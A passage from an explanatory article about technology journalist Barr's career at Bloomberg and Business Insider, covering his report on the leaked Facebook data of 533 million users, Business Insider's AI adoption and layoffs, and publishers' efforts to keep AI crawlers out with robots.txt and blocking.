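Apple, like Google, made money this way when it began letting app developers aim ads at searches for a competitor's name, according to AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication. Three consumer goods marketers told AdExchanger that Amazon went further and used the number of searches for a brand to persuade its owner to sell on the site.

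The longer version also lists the story's editors, including Jillian Ward, who was Barr's boss when he joined Bloomberg.

### Facebook's leaked user data

Some of Barr's other Bloomberg stories were quick reports of the day's news. Fortune carried one in March 2020 about Bill Gates leaving Microsoft's board, and another that December about Apple's plans for a self-driving car. The Apple story's headline ends with "report says", so another outlet had evidently published the news first.

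On 3 April 2021, Barr and Kurt Wagner covered a Business Insider report that someone had posted the personal details of 533 million Facebook users on a hacking forum, free to anyone (Barr and Wagner (2021), *Facebook data on 533 million users reemerges online for free*). The details included phone numbers, full names, locations, birth dates and some email addresses. Business Insider, which hired Barr the following month, had checked several records by matching known users' phone numbers to the Facebook IDs in the file. It had tested others by entering email addresses into Facebook's password-reset page, which reveals part of a user's phone number. Barr and Wagner credited Business Insider for this work and did not claim to have repeated it.

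A Facebook spokesperson told the reporters that the data was old, had been reported on in the press in 2019, and came from a problem the company fixed in August of that year. Alon Gal of the cybercrime research firm Hudson Rock, who had found the data that Saturday, said it was surfacing again because people who hold a large or rare database try to make money from it for as long as they can, but once they start selling copies, it eventually leaks.

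Facebook's answer was accurate but incomplete, and it was little comfort to the people whose data had leaked. Fixing the flaw in 2019 could prevent similar leaks, but Barr and Wagner pointed out that the company had little power over data that was already out. Many people keep the same phone number for years and dates of birth don't change, so the leaked details could still be accurate.

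## Editing and writing about AI at Business Insider

At Insider, Barr went back to managing coverage of companies he had once reported on. In a March 2022 memo posted on Talking Biz News, Matt Turner praised the desk's work on Amazon, Meta and the gig economy but named no stories, so an outsider can't tell which ones Barr shaped. Turner also didn't mention AI, which was a much smaller subject for business reporters until OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later.

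Barr described his job in Insider's *Right now, the big trends in tech are really all about labor*, the text of a 2022 Twitter conversation with him and Matt Weinberger, the deputy editor for cloud computing. Barr said he oversaw technology coverage "behind the paywall", meaning stories only subscribers can read. People will pay for such stories only if they can't easily get the same thing free elsewhere, which fits his advice that ambitious reporters should find sources and then find more. He said knowledgeable sources make stories stronger, which makes the writing and headlines easier. The reports on Facebook's forecasts and on pay at Google's car project both depended on such sources. The advice is less useful for a story like the Google Photos error, where the facts were already public and the reporter had to explain them.

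He also thought technology reporters no longer all needed to be in San Francisco. Remote work and the city's high cost of living were sending technology workers across the United States, and an editor who hired elsewhere could find reporters "who think differently". Weinberger still saw an advantage in living in San Francisco, where he could install a new app and then stumble on the startup's offices while looking for lunch.

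When the interviewer asked about trends, Barr wondered whether most devices would still be made in China and whether chip production would really return to the United States and Europe. He also expected remote work to change cloud products radically.

Barr came closest to discussing AI in a remark about Facebook, which was moving away from showing people their friends' posts and towards TikTok's method. TikTok's software uses what a person has watched to predict what will hold their attention next, and it can show them videos from strangers. Barr called this smart and powerful, and added "(and chilling?)". The aside suggests some unease, but he did not say what he feared or what anyone should do about it.

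In the interview, Barr also said he had written a book, *The Travel Bug*, about his wife's year-long trip around the world in 2003. He evidently went too, since he remembered India from that year. The trip probably explains the gap in his early career between Bloomberg and MarketWatch.

### The newsletter and Barr's views on AI

From 2025, the newsletter gave Barr a regular place to argue his views, but Roush did not report which technology subjects it would cover. "Robotaxi reality check", his prize-winning commentary with Lloyd Lee, was about AI-driven cars, but the prize list gives only its title.

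Coverage of Barr outside Business Insider does not report what he has argued about AI companies' use of publishers' work, the cost of building and running AI models, or AI's effect on software jobs. No interview or independent report has been found that gives his views on AI safety, catastrophic risk or regulation. He may well have written about any of these topics in the newsletter. His assignments and his desk's headlines do not show his opinions, because editors regularly publish stories whose conclusions are the reporters' own.

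### Business Insider's stake in AI and search

Business Insider was shrinking as Barr's newsletter began. In May 2025, the month after Roush's announcement, the company laid off about a fifth of its staff. Chief executive Barbara Peng told employees that the company was "fully embracing AI", according to Fox News. She said 70% of them already used Enterprise ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot for businesses, and the goal was 100%. TheWrap's *Business Insider Chief Revenue Officer and Global Head of Sales Step Down* reported that the company also turned towards events and away from what it called "traffic-sensitive businesses".

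More cuts came a year later. On 14 May 2026 Jamie Heller, the editor in chief, told staff in a memo that the newsroom would scale back "in a few places", including legal affairs, while investing in others, such as workplace and markets (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider EIC*). She did not say how many people were leaving or what the changes meant for technology coverage. Six days later Peng announced that she was leaving. She planned to run the company until 30 June, and Christian Baesler was to step in as interim lead (Roush, 2026, *Business Insider CEO Peng is departing*).

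Publishers that depend on visitors worry about AI because it disrupts their long-standing exchange with search engines. Search engines use programs called crawlers to copy web pages so they can list them in search results. Publishers allow this because the results bring them readers, who see advertisements and sometimes subscribe. If a search engine instead uses the pages to write an answer at the top of the results, many people have no reason to click. Axios' *AI leaves web in the lurch* (2025) reported that chatbots were already intercepting web traffic and reducing publishers' revenue.

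The Pew Research Center measured the difference in March 2025, when it recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, including 68,879 Google searches. People clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an AI summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

The summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google could be showing them mostly for simple questions, which might lead to fewer clicks anyway. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for making AI companies pay for access to websites, notes that Pew did not claim causation. Pew also identified the searches with summaries by rerunning them later, so some volunteers may have seen a different page.

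A publisher that wants to keep AI crawlers out usually starts with robots.txt, a plain text file on its website. The format dates from 1994. The file lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that lets Google's search crawler go anywhere, bars two of OpenAI's crawlers from the whole site, and bars all others from one directory.

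Compliance is voluntary because the file does not block access. A well-behaved crawler reads the file first and skips the pages it lists, but the site will normally send those pages to a crawler that never reads the file. According to *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), ignoring the file is not clearly illegal, and a publisher can exclude a crawler it has never heard of only by excluding all crawlers.

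Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites and found that most large AI companies obeyed robots.txt, but ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did not. According to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025), the AI search company Perplexity said it complied, but the developer Robb Knight found that it did not, and Wired found the same on its own site and those of its sister magazines.

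Publishers can also block crawlers outright. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, announced that it would block AI crawlers unless a site's owner allowed them, and it was testing a system for charging them per page request. But Liu and colleagues found that such blocking could not stop Google from training AI on a site's pages. Google has no separate training crawler to block, so a publisher can only ask it, through robots.txt, not to train on the site's pages. Blocking Google's ordinary crawler would risk the site's place in search results.

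There is also a good argument against blocking crawlers. Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, argued that as sites shut them out, ordinary readers also face more logins, subscription demands and tests to prove they are human. Some crawlers archive pages or improve security, and CJR noted that publishers may want to allow those.

Business Insider has interests on both sides of this dispute. It can lose readers and advertising when AI companies use publishers' work to answer questions, but it also uses OpenAI's chatbot throughout its own business. This is worth knowing when reading what Barr or his colleagues write about AI and the web, but it is not evidence that the company's interests determine what he writes.
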